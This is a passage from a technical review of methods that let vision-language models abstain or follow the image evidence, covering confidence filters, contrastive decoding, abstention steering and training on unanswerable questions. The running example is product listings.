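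$$\text{DSE} = -\sum_i p_i \log_{10} p_i$$

Suppose the question is what temperature to wash the striped shirt at, and nine replies give 30 °C, four give 40 °C and two recommend a cold wash. The shares are 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, and the entropy is 0.40. The entropy would be 0 if all fifteen replies were identical and 1.18 if they were all different.

Wienholt and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.6 and 0.3, about half and a quarter of the maximum. With the stricter threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, and it answered 334 of the 706 questions (47.3%). For GPT-4.1, they report a rise from 54.8% to 63.8% with 499 questions answered, but their results for the two parts of the test imply that accuracy rose to 68.3%.

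An answer can pass even the strict threshold when the replies disagree a lot. For example, nine replies of "30 °C" and six of "40 °C" have an entropy of 0.29, which is low enough to pass.

Much of GPT-4o's improvement came from withholding questions about what was abnormal in the scan. These made up 125 of the 500 questions in the larger part of the test, and GPT-4o got only 13.6% of them right. The strict filter withheld 114 of them. A simple rule that skipped all 125 would have left 375 questions with an accuracy of 74.1%, slightly better than the looser filter's 72.2% on 392. The strict filter was more accurate than the rule, with 79.0% on 305, and it found the difficult questions without being told which they were.

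For GPT-4.1, consistency did not help on the abnormality questions. The model answered 31 of them consistently but got only three of those right, a slightly lower rate than on all 125. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that a model that repeats the same mistake has low entropy, and they advise radiologists to verify any answer before acting on it. An accuracy of 76.3% is also too low if the penalty for an error is five times the reward for a right answer, since the break-even point is then 83%. At the prices they assumed, the method cost about $0.72 per question, mostly for comparing the replies. That would be expensive for a catalogue with millions of blank fields.

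### Ordinary photos and galaxies

All these signals depend on a model's output becoming less certain when the image is unclear. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, tested this on images with a known degree of ambiguity. They added increasing amounts of noise or blur to ordinary photos and asked models to sort them into ten categories, such as cat and automobile. They also used galaxy images that volunteers had classified by shape, taking disagreement among the volunteers as a sign of ambiguity.

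When the prompt allowed "unknown" as an answer, the models rejected more of the photos as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the rest was much higher than without that option. The option barely helped on the galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick also had the models write 20 captions for each image and measured how much the captions differed. The captions of ordinary photos varied more as the noise increased, but those of galaxies varied no more for ambiguous images than for clear ones. The models' confidence in repeated answers also stayed about the same.

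Wang and Nalisnick suggest that the models know too little about galaxies to notice that an image is ambiguous. This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it by teaching a model about galaxies. It would also apply to specialised products. For example, a model that can't distinguish two weaves may give both the same name every time.

Lack of expertise can also cause over-refusal. In another of their tests, GPT-4o mini had to classify heart traces and reject pictures of random lines. It rejected all 500 of those pictures, but only 36% of its rejections were correct, which implies that it also rejected about 890 of the 1,000 real traces.

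### Recovering answers that were right

A strict threshold withholds many right answers. For BLIP2, an early open model, a risk limit of 10% left fewer than 4% of the questions in one test answered, and withheld 94% of the right answers. Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues (2024), in *Selective "Selective Prediction"*, tried to recover some of these by looking for more evidence in the image:

1. The model gives an answer with low confidence, for example that a floor has tiles in two colours.
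2. A language model writes related questions, such as what colours the tiles are.
3. The vision-language model answers them. The system keeps an answer ("red and white") only if its confidence is high and it makes the original answer more or less likely.
4. If the collected answers imply the original one, the system releases it. Otherwise it asks more questions, and abstains if it reaches a set number of rounds.

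With a risk limit of 20%, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 59.3% to 72.7%, while risk rose from 16.5% to 19.5%. By these figures, about a third of the additional answers were wrong, although the method aims for no more than a fifth. Overall risk stayed under the limit only because the original threshold had been stricter than necessary. A slightly lower threshold would also have raised coverage, so a fair comparison would hold risk equal. With a 10% limit, the method's risk exceeded the limit for all three models tested, reaching 14.3% for BLIP2.

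The approach still has an advantage for a shop, because a person can check the collected answers. *SIEVES* (2026) develops this idea by scoring both an answer and the visual evidence for it.

### Confident answers without evidence

A low confidence score means that the answer may be wrong, which is different from the listing not containing it. Suppose a shop applies the 0.3 threshold to four questions:

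| Question | Does the listing settle it? | Fifteen replies | Entropy | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the striped shirt | Yes | 15 "blue with white stripes" | 0 | Answers |
| Number of buttons | Yes, with careful counting | 6 "seven", 5 "eight", 4 "six" | 0.47 | Withholds |
| Washing temperature | No | 9 "30 °C", 4 "40 °C", 2 "cold" | 0.40 | Withholds |
| Fabric of a kurta, not stated | No | 15 "cotton" | 0 | Answers |

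Withholding the number of buttons is sensible if the model can't count them, but telling the customer that the listing doesn't show them would be false. The answer about the kurta's fabric is a more serious failure, because a strong language prior produces the same answer every time and the filter releases it. Better calibration doesn't solve this. If 80% of such kurtas are cotton, a confidence of 80% is perfectly calibrated, and answering "cotton" scores higher on average than abstaining under effective reliability at $c = 1$.

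Removing the evidence can even make a model more confident. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), the medical model MedGemma had a confidence of 57 in its chosen answer with the real mammogram and 95 with a blank image or no image, while its confidence in the correct answer fell.

Ortiz found a milder problem with video. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a threshold on stated confidence cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, and the model answered 63.7% of the questions. When Ortiz reduced the number of frames from 18 to 6, the median confidence stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect a lack of evidence. But the same threshold kept the error rate at about 9% while the share of questions answered fell to 53.7%, so confidence must have dropped on some of the questions that the missing frames affected. Six frames may also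 have been enough to answer many of the others.

A more direct test is to alter the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities. Depending on the model and the test, the probabilities hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the questions. In six examples, three models all gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.99, and the blur didn't affect that confidence, so no threshold on token probability could have caught these errors.

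An answer that stays the same when the photo is blurred isn't always a bad sign, though. A blue shirt still looks blue when blurred, so a model that relies on the photo should give the same colour. This may be one reason the blur measure was not a better filter overall. Ordinary token confidence was the best predictor of errors in 10 of 18 combinations of model and test, and the blur measure alone was best in only one.

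Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, train a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the model's answer will be right. For each right answer in the training data, they also penalize the probe unless its confidence is clearly higher with the real image than with a black one. Once trained, the probe needs only the real image. Its average AUROC across five models was 78.6%, the best of the eight methods compared.

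But the probe still predicts whether an answer is right, and the penalty applies to every right answer, including lucky guesses. If the model guesses "cotton" and the kurta is cotton, training pushes the probe to be more confident with the photo than without it, even if the photo had no bearing on the answer. To measure this failure, a shop would have to test the filter on listings known to lack the answer and count any fabric named as an error.

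## Can a model be made to follow the evidence, or to decline, without retraining?

A confidence filter acts only after the model has chosen an answer. Other methods change how the model chooses, or revise what it has written, without changing the trained weights. Most are designed to make the model follow the photo more closely, and a few are designed to make it decline to answer.

### Subtracting the guess

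Visual contrastive decoding runs the model twice at each step, once with the real image and once with a distorted copy, and favours the tokens that the real image makes more likely. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, distort the copy by adding random noise. One of their examples is a photo of a black banana. As the noise increases, "black" becomes less likely and "yellow" and "green" gain, so the noisy copy gives a rough idea of what the model would guess without good evidence. The method subtracts that guess:

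$$s = (1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha z' = z + \alpha\,(z - z')$$

Here $z$ is a token's score with the real image, $z'$ is its score with the distorted one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the contrast, usually 1. Suppose the question is what colour the striped shirt is, with these invented scores:

| Token | Real image | Distorted image | Contrasted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "black" | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.2 = 1.8 |
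| "blue" | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would choose "black". With the contrast, it chooses "blue", because the real image raises the score of "blue" by 1.0 and lowers the score of "black" by 0.2.

Subtraction can also promote nonsense tokens. If "turnip" scored −3 with the real image and −9 with the distorted one, its contrasted score would be 3.0 and it would beat "blue". To prevent this, Leng and colleagues add a plausibility cut-off, which keeps a token only if its probability with the real image is at least $\beta$ times that of the most likely token. Their setting of $\beta = 0.1$ removes "turnip", which is 0.7% as likely as "black", and keeps "blue", which is 61% as likely.

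The main relatives keep the subtraction and change what the model compares the real input with:

- **Instruction contrastive decoding**, from Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, keeps the photo intact and adds a misleading instruction to the prompt.
- **Language-contrastive decoding**, from Manevich and Tsarfaty (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models (LVLMs) via Language-Contrastive Decoding (LCD)*, uses the language model's scores without the image.
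- **Self-introspective decoding (SID)** keeps only the image tokens that the early layers treat as least important.
- **AvisC** also alters the image tokens inside the model, choosing them by the attention they receive.

The 2026 method from Yu and colleagues weakens risky attention heads, then adds the altered model's scores to the original model's scores instead of subtracting them.

### More accurate, or readier to say yes?

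Leng and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 5.8 points on POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects. Their precision and recall figures show that some of the gain comes from answering "yes" more often. On the adversarial MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" to 83% of the objects that were present, up from 73%, but also to 22% of the absent ones, up from about 15%. Its accuracy rose by two points even though it invented more objects. In contrast, InstructBLIP gave fewer false "yes" answers, and its recall hardly changed.

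Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that such shifts explain the apparent success of contrastive decoding. They compared it with greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5, using questions about MSCOCO photos and about GQA, another image collection. Half of the correct answers are "yes" in both cases:

| Questions | Greedy: accuracy | Greedy: yes share | Contrastive: accuracy | Contrastive: yes share |
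|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | 87.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 46.4% |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9% | 54.0% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

The model answered "yes" too rarely on the first set and too often on the second, so contrastive decoding helped on the first and hurt on the second by making "yes" more likely on both. It has this effect because the model mostly answers "no" when the image is noisy, and subtracting the noisy-image prediction favours "yes". Yin and colleagues then tried a rule without contrast that outputs "yes" whenever the two answers are about equally likely. It reached 89.6% on the first set, one percentage point above contrastive decoding.

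Their second explanation was the cut-off. Leng and colleagues compared their method with random sampling, which sometimes picks an unlikely answer. In one example, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The cut-off is a tenth of 91.2%, or 9.12%, so it removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly, as it would with greedy decoding. On the adversarial GQA questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 75.1% with sampling, 76.3% with the cut-off alone and 76.4% with the full method. On the random questions, the cut-off accounted for only 1.6 of the 2.8 points gained, but the share of "yes" answers also rose, from 45.6% to 52.5%.

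### Newer tests of the critique

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found that visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of LLaVA-1.5's false "yes" answers on POPE further towards "yes", although it is meant to push the model away from "yes" when the object is absent. The push was almost as large as for correct "yes" answers (3.3 points of score against 3.6). They also tried adding one fixed number, which contains no information about any image, to the "yes" score on every question. This gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the best number on the same questions, which slightly inflates its accuracy.

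Their caption results extend the critique to newer models. These are the shares of captions that mention an absent object:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cut-off only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

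Greedy decoding performed best for every model and needs only one run. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers of similar size, LLaVA-1.5's rate was 51.4%, better than with the real contrast.

A November 2026 benchmark gives a more favourable picture of some relatives. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, showed models 2,000 photos with five objects to choose from and read the scores before any cut-off. They then checked whether the contrast raised real objects more than absent ones. In the shirt example it does, since "blue" gains 1.0 and "black" loses 0.2. The results for LLaVA-1.5 on questions with one right option were:

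| Method | Contrast favours the real object | Accuracy at $\alpha = 1$ | Accuracy at $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The original method favoured the wrong objects more than half the time, and a stronger contrast made it worse. AvisC favoured the real object on at least 92% of questions in all eight combinations of model and question format. The instruction method was less dependable. With the larger InstructBLIP model, it favoured the real object only 5.6% of the time, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

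On yes-or-no questions, AvisC raised the rate of correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the rate of false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. Simply answering "yes" more often could not have lowered the false rate. SID raised both rates, but its overall accuracy was slightly higher than AvisC's (84.7% against 84.5%), so this difference can't be seen from accuracy alone.

The critique therefore applies to visual contrastive decoding but not to every method built on the same formula. Bendre and colleagues did not test AvisC. *CONCOR*'s main test uses multiple-choice questions and models from 2023, so it is weaker evidence of how well AvisC would work on long descriptions or with current models.

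Methods that edit hidden states can also beat greedy decoding. In *From Suppression to Repair*, Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected hidden states for 5,000 images, each with one faithful and one hallucinated description. They looked for directions prominent in the hallucinated states but outside the main directions of the faithful ones. As the model writes, their method moves its hidden state along these directions towards the faithful states, and moves it further if it resembles the hallucinated ones. Across three models from 2023, this cut the share of captions that mention an absent object by 13.9% to 46.8% compared with greedy decoding. Word overlap with human captions also improved, though producing shorter captions could improve both scores.

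### A different answer is still an answer

All these methods change the model's output, but none of them alone makes the model decline. In the earlier washing example, "30" has the highest score and "not", the start of "not stated", has the lowest. If the photo shows nothing about washing, distorting it may leave all the scores unchanged. The difference $z - z'$ is then zero, and the model still writes "30".

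The contrast could even work against abstention. A model that handles poor photos well should be more likely to answer "not visible" when the image is noisy, and subtracting the noisy scores would lower the score of that reply. The cut-off can have the same effect. In the washing example, "not" is 14% as likely as "30", so it is kept at $\beta = 0.1$ but removed at 0.2, which Bendre and colleagues also used.

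### Steering towards abstention

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, change the hidden states to make the model more willing to decline. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. In LLaVA-1.6, their main test model, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the list has 32,768 features. The autoencoder gives each feature $j$ an activation $a_j$, which is zero for nearly all of them, and rebuilds the hidden state from the rest:

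$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the feature's direction and $b$ is a constant. Because few features are active at once, researchers can sometimes link a feature to a recognisable concept or behaviour.

Hasanov and colleagues find and use the features in four steps:

1. They take 5,000 answerable questions about GQA photos and make 20,000 unanswerable ones, by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the right option. Every question offers "Unanswerable" as a choice.
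2. They keep the unanswerable questions on which the model already abstains and the answerable ones that it gets right.
3. For each feature, they subtract its average activation on the second group from its average on the first. The largest positive differences mark features linked to abstaining, and the largest negative ones mark features linked to committing to an answer.
4. While the model reads the prompt, they add the directions of the top three abstaining features to the hidden state of every token, including the image tokens, and subtract those of the top three committing features. They stop before the model writes its answer.

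At layer 24, the best single feature almost perfectly separated cases where the model abstained from cases where it answered, with average activations of 19.9 and 4.5 respectively.

Pushing every question equally would also make the model decline questions it could answer. A gate therefore scales the push by a number between 0 and 1:

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u - \tau)/T}}$$

The input $u$ is the average activation of the abstaining features at the end of the prompt. Hasanov and colleagues set $\tau$ halfway between the average $u$ for abstaining cases and the average for answered cases, and $T$ to a quarter of the distance between those averages. A question with the average $u$ for abstaining cases therefore gets 88% of the full push, and one with the average for answered cases gets 12%.

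The gate relies on the model's own signal, so it can help only if the model detects that evidence is missing. If the model misreads a blurred care label as "30", the abstaining features may stay inactive and the gate may stay nearly closed.

### Small gains over a confidence threshold

On UNK-VQA, which adds an "unanswerable" option to questions about altered and unaltered photos, the main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the two kinds of question:

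| Method | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompt that urges abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Self-evaluation, best confidence baseline | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Steering without the autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2% |
| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

Dr. No has the best balance, but by a small margin. Its 95% interval (38.0 to 39.5) overlaps that of self-evaluation (36.9 to 38.8). Steering with directions from the raw hidden states came within half a point of Dr. No, so the autoencoder added little here. A simpler method, raising the score of the "unanswerable" option by a fixed amount, reached 38.0% at its best setting. Six randomly chosen features gave only 35.6%, so the choice of features does matter.

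On MM-UPD, the score is dual accuracy, which also requires a right answer to each faulty question's intact partner. The confidence figures below are the best of six baselines in each column:

| Method | Right option missing | Options from another question | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Best confidence baseline | 41.3% | 49.4% | 54.9% |
| Dr. No | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
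| Dr. No with a prompt that urges abstention | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |

Without the extra prompt, Dr. No beats the confidence baselines only when the picture is wrong. It averages 44.4% over the three columns, compared with 48.1% for the best single baseline. It does worst when the right option is missing. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that low confidence is a better sign of a missing option than the features they found, perhaps because none of the options fits the photo. A quarter of the unanswerable questions used to find the features lacked the right option, but the second step kept only questions on which the model already abstained, so few of this kind may have remained.

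The gain on wrong pictures would matter most to a shop, because the evidence is missing only in those cases. The gain did not appear with Qwen3.5-2B, a newer and smaller model, for which Dr. No scored 50.7% and the best confidence baseline scored 55.9%. On UNK-VQA, Dr. No again scored slightly higher, at 39.6% against 38.3%.

Both benchmarks also give the model a way to abstain, and Pramono and colleagues' steering had little effect without one. Dr. No's results do not show that it would do better on an ordinary customer's question. The shop also doesn't learn what is missing from the listing when the model chooses "unanswerable" from a list.

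### Checking a draft

Another option is to let the model write its answer, then find and fix unsupported claims. Woodpecker and LURE, both cited in *SARGO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), correct finished descriptions. Woodpecker checks them against the image with other visual tools, while LURE uses a model trained to revise them.

A newer system from Ren and colleagues checks objects with a detector, a separate model that takes a phrase and returns matching image regions with scores. Suppose a description of the striped shirt mentions a tie. The system sends the detector four phrasings: "tie", "a photo of tie", "an image containing tie" and "tie in the scene". If the tie is real, all four should return high-scoring regions in the same place. If the detector mistook a fold in the fabric for a tie, the regions are more likely to be scattered.

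The system scores each claim by taking the geometric mean of the strength of the matches and their agreement on location, so one weak value pulls the score down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, a strength of 0.8 and an agreement of 0.2 give $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$, while their ordinary average is 0.5. The system then filters out claims that score below a threshold. For LLaVA-1.5, this cut the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image from 13.8% to 8.2%. For yes-or-no questions, the system instead adjusts the balance between "yes" and "no", and accuracy rose by 3.2 points on the adversarial POPE questions.

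Checkers make mistakes too. If the detector misses a small button, the system may delete a true statement about it. Most hallucination scores don't penalise such omissions. In tests by Li and colleagues on Qwen3-VL-4B, one earlier training method lowered the share of invented objects from 8.0% to 5.9%, but it also lowered the share of real objects that the descriptions covered from 74.2% to 66.6%.

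An object detector can't check a washing temperature. For product answers, the checker needs both the photo and the text, and it should replace an unsupported value with a statement of what is missing. "Wash at 30 °C" would become "The listing does not give a washing temperature", an evidence-based refusal that the first model doesn't have to produce. A general-purpose model could act as the checker, but such models found few of the real errors in recent captions, so a shop would have to measure how many invented values it misses.

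### Cost and access

The methods differ in how much they slow the model down and in how much of it they need to reach:

| Method | Extra cost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | A second run of the model for every token | Scores for the whole vocabulary |
| SID and AvisC | A second run, which SID shortens by dropping image tokens | Scores and internal image tokens |
| Hidden-state repair | About 19% fewer tokens per second, after a one-off calibration | Hidden states and paired descriptions |
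| Dr. No | About 1% more time and 0.5 GiB of memory | Hidden states, labelled questions and an autoencoder trained for that model |
| Checking a draft with a detector | Four detector queries per object | The finished text and the image |

Dr. No's added running time was measured on only ten questions, but it should generally be small because the method changes the prompt's hidden states once and needs no second run. Finding the features takes more work, and a team that switches models would have to find them again with a new autoencoder.

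Many commercial models expose neither hidden states nor scores for the whole vocabulary, so checking the draft is the only method in the table that can work with them. Even the detector system needs the model's "yes" and "no" scores to adjust a yes-or-no answer, though not to filter a description. A team that runs an open model can use any of these methods, but it should first try greedy decoding, which needs no extra computation and beat every contrastive method in Bendre and colleagues' caption tests.

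## How are models trained to decline questions the evidence cannot settle?

Developers can also train a model to decline by showing it questions that the source does not answer, paired with the replies they want. Ordinary training data contain few such questions, so most teams make them by altering answerable ones.

### Making unanswerable examples

Five alterations are common. Each turns an answerable question about the striped shirt into a matched pair of training examples:

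| Alteration | Answerable version | Altered version | Target reply to the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the image | "What type of collar does the shirt have?" | The same question, with a photo of a handbag | "The photo shows a handbag, and the text doesn't describe the shirt's collar." |
| Ask about an absent object | "What is the hanger made of?" | "What is the belt made of?" | "The listing doesn't show or mention a belt." |
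| Insert a false premise | "How long are the sleeves?" | "Why are the sleeves short?" | "The shirt has long sleeves." |
| Remove the right option | "Is it striped, checked or plain?" | "Is it floral, checked or plain?" | "None of these. The shirt is striped." |
| Delete the text with the answer | "What fabric is it?" | The same question, with the description cut to "Soft shirt for everyday wear" | "The listing doesn't state the fabric." |

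Only the image swap and the deletion remove evidence. In the other cases, the listing still contains what the model needs to correct the question or reject the options. A model trained only on those other cases would get no practice with missing information, such as the washing temperature.

Deleting text works only if it removes every copy of the answer. If the seller had titled the listing "Men's striped cotton shirt", deleting "cotton" from the description would leave the fabric in the title, and the target reply "The listing doesn't state the fabric" would be false. Many such examples would teach the model to overlook evidence in the listing. The same problem arises when the title says "striped" and the photo shows stripes, because deleting the word or swapping the photo alone leaves the pattern in the other. After each alteration, someone therefore has to check the question against the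 whole listing and discard the example if any part still answers it.

Vardi, Nir and Shamir (2025) needed similar checks in *CLIP-UP* and reviewed by hand 789 pairs of multiple-choice questions with the same three kinds of fault as MM-UPD. The supplement explains that removing the right option makes a question unanswerable only if all the other options are clearly wrong, and many tests deliberately include a plausible second-best answer. Swapping the image works only if the question is specific to the original picture. "What emotion does this image convey?" suits almost any picture, so it stays answerable after a swap.

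An alteration can also give the model a shortcut, as the blank patches in TUBench's tables did. If every shortened description comes with a refusal, the model may learn to decline whenever a description is short. Deleting an irrelevant word, such as "everyday", from some descriptions that still answer the question would weaken the link between length and refusal.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest method trains the model to reproduce the target replies. If $x$ is the image, text and question, and $y_t$ is token $t$ of the target reply, the loss is

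$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the token after the earlier ones. Training lowers the loss by making the target reply more likely.

An early dataset, LRV-Instruction from 2023, mixed ordinary instructions with ones about objects or properties the picture didn't contain. Cha and colleagues then turned the "don't know" questions they had collected from VQA v2 into a training set called IDK-Instructions. It has 13,807 questions with two replies each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the replies from the question and the annotators' answers, without the image.

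After training on IDK-Instructions and other added data, LLaVA-1.5 expressed uncertainty on 83.7% of held-out "don't know" questions, up from 3.7%. Its accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 75% to 69.5%. A version trained without IDK-Instructions but with the other added data scored 73.6%, so IDK-Instructions probably accounts for about four of the 5.5 points lost. But accuracy on questions that need outside knowledge rose from 68.8% to 73.6%.

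The POPE results also show this drawback. On the random questions, the share of "yes" answers fell from 48.7% to 37.8%, although half the objects were present. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that the model recognised about 73% of the objects present, down from 88%.

The gain in expressed uncertainty also depends partly on how replies were scored. Cha and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained a phrase such as "not sure", "depend" or "none". One of their target replies, about how quickly someone can reach a food market, expresses uncertainty but then adds that it "may take about 5 minutes or 1 minute". Suresh and colleagues would count that as an attempted answer. A model trained on such replies might tell a customer that it isn't sure about the washing temperature but that it may be 30 °C.

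Instruction tuning can make a model better at abstaining, even without special refusal data. Among the older models Shukor and colleagues tested, the instruction-tuned versions of IDEFICS were better at abstaining on absurd questions than the versions without that tuning.

### Learning from pairs of replies

Preference training also shows the model a reply to avoid. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, each example has a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ to the same input. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred reply, relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of itself from before training:

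$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, $\beta$ sets how much a given change counts, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$.

Suppose the preferred reply is "The listing gives no washing temperature" and the rejected one is "30 °C". At the start, the model and its copy assign the same probabilities to both replies, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of "30 °C", the bracket is 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.63. But the loss would fall by the same amount if the refusal became no more likely and the probability of "30 °C" dropped to a quarter of what it was. The lost probability could then go to "40 °C", which is no better supported.

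Zhu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and two relatives, SimPO and ORPO, which need no frozen copy. GPT-4o and o1 wrote the honest replies to MoHoBench-style questions, and the rejected replies came from models that had tried to answer. To prevent over-refusal, half of the training data came from an existing set of preferences about ordinary images. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

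| Training | Unanswerable: declined | Quality of the stated reason (1–10) | Accuracy on MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 6.99 | 50.9% |
| Supervised | 98.9% | 3.10 | 49.8% |
| DPO | 83.0% | 6.20 | 50.6% |
| SimPO | 99.6% | 5.44 | 50.6% |
| ORPO | 97.5% | 3.69 | 47.8% |

The supervised model declined nearly everything, but the judge scored its reasons about the same as refusals with no explanation. Of the trained versions, the DPO version gave the best reasons for all three models tested. For a shop that wants to know what a listing lacks, better reasons could matter more than a 16-point higher abstention rate.

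It is hard to judge from this table how much the training makes models decline questions they could answer. MMMU consists of exam-style questions about pictures, mostly multiple-choice, and accuracy on it doesn't show how often a model would decline an ordinary answerable question. Suresh and colleagues trained three models with the same four methods, and none refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image. That is also a weak test, because almost any image allows some description. In the worst case, 33.2% of a trained model's replies to unanswerable questions mixed refusal with an attempt to answer.

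### Giving the model a match signal

CLIP-UP leaves the original model frozen and gives it an extra input that indicates how well the question fits the image. The signal comes from a version of CLIP. For a multiple-choice question, it works in three steps:

1. It joins the question to each option, as in "What pattern is it? Striped", and turns each combination into a vector $v_i$. It also turns the image into a vector $v_I$.
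2. It multiplies the image vector by each text vector, number by number: $u_i = v_I \odot v_i$. If an option fits the image, the numbers in $u_i$ should add up to a high total.
3. A single trained layer converts the products for all the options into one new vector, which enters the language model alongside the image and the question.

If the right option is missing or the image is wrong, none of the options should fit well. For an open-ended question, the method multiplies the image vector by the vector for the question alone. The target reply to every unanswerable question is "I cannot answer", so the training doesn't teach the model to name what is missing.

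Vardi and colleagues also tested a fuller version that trains adapters inside the language model and feeds the same signal into them. On MM-UPD, with results averaged over its three kinds of fault, they compared both versions with a prompt that invites abstention and with ordinary adapter training:

| Model | Method | Intact: correct | Faulty: correct | Dual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Prompt only | 75.8% | 50.3% | 39.0% |
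| | Ordinary adapters | 60.0% | 87.0% | 53.7% |
| | CLIP-UP, frozen model | 61.0% | 87.8% | 54.1% |
| | CLIP-UP with adapters | 70.2% | 86.6% | 62.3% |
| Ovis2-16B | Prompt only | 87.0% | 80.2% | 71.7% |
| | Ordinary adapters | 85.9% | 87.6% | 76.7% |
| | CLIP-UP, frozen model | 83.5% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| | CLIP-UP with adapters | 87.5% | 90.2% | 80.6% |

Phi scored about 15 points lower on intact questions with the frozen model than with the prompt, while Ovis scored less than four points lower. Vardi and colleagues suggest that some of the lost correct answers didn't reflect real knowledge, because a model can find the right option by eliminating the others. But the loss can be larger on open-ended questions, where there are no options to eliminate. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on answerable open-ended questions fell from 68.4% to 39.7% with the frozen version and to 57.6% with adapters. These drops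 include both needless refusals and new wrong answers, so they don't measure the over-refusal rate.

Most of the benefit comes from training the model to decline rather than from the match signal. LLaVA-1.5's dual accuracy on MM-UPD was 4.9% without training and 51.2% after training with the signal. When Vardi and colleagues replaced the signal with one learned vector that was the same for every question, accuracy was still 45.3%. The signal's information about the particular image therefore added about six points.

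A user can also weaken the effect without retraining by mixing the new vector with random noise. The supplement to *CLIP-UP* reports that with a mix of 70% vector and 30% noise, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on intact questions rose from 59.7% to 62.3%, while its score on faulty ones fell from 80.3% to 69.1%.

The method is also limited for product questions because its signal compares the question only with the photo, not with the description. A question about fabric could therefore look unanswerable even when the description lists the fabric as "cotton". A version for listings would need to compare the question with the text in a similar way.

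### Deciding before answering

The Rep2Act method, from He and Chen, targets models that register missing evidence but answer anyway. It trains the model to begin with a decision, either A for answerable or U for unanswerable. The model then writes its reasoning and its reply. The training loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + L_{\text{route}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{margin}} + L_{\text{RC}}$$

- $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the supervised loss on the target text.
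- $L_{\text{route}}$ trains a small classifier to predict A or U from the hidden states in later layers, where the two kinds of question are easiest to separate.
- $L_{\text{margin}}$ pushes the scores of the two letters apart. For an unanswerable question it is $\max(0,\ 1 - (v_U - v_A))$, where $v_U$ and $v_A$ are the scores. If the washing question gives U a score of 2.4 and A a score of 2.0, the model already prefers U, but the lead is only 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero when the lead is 1. For an answerable question, the letters trade places.
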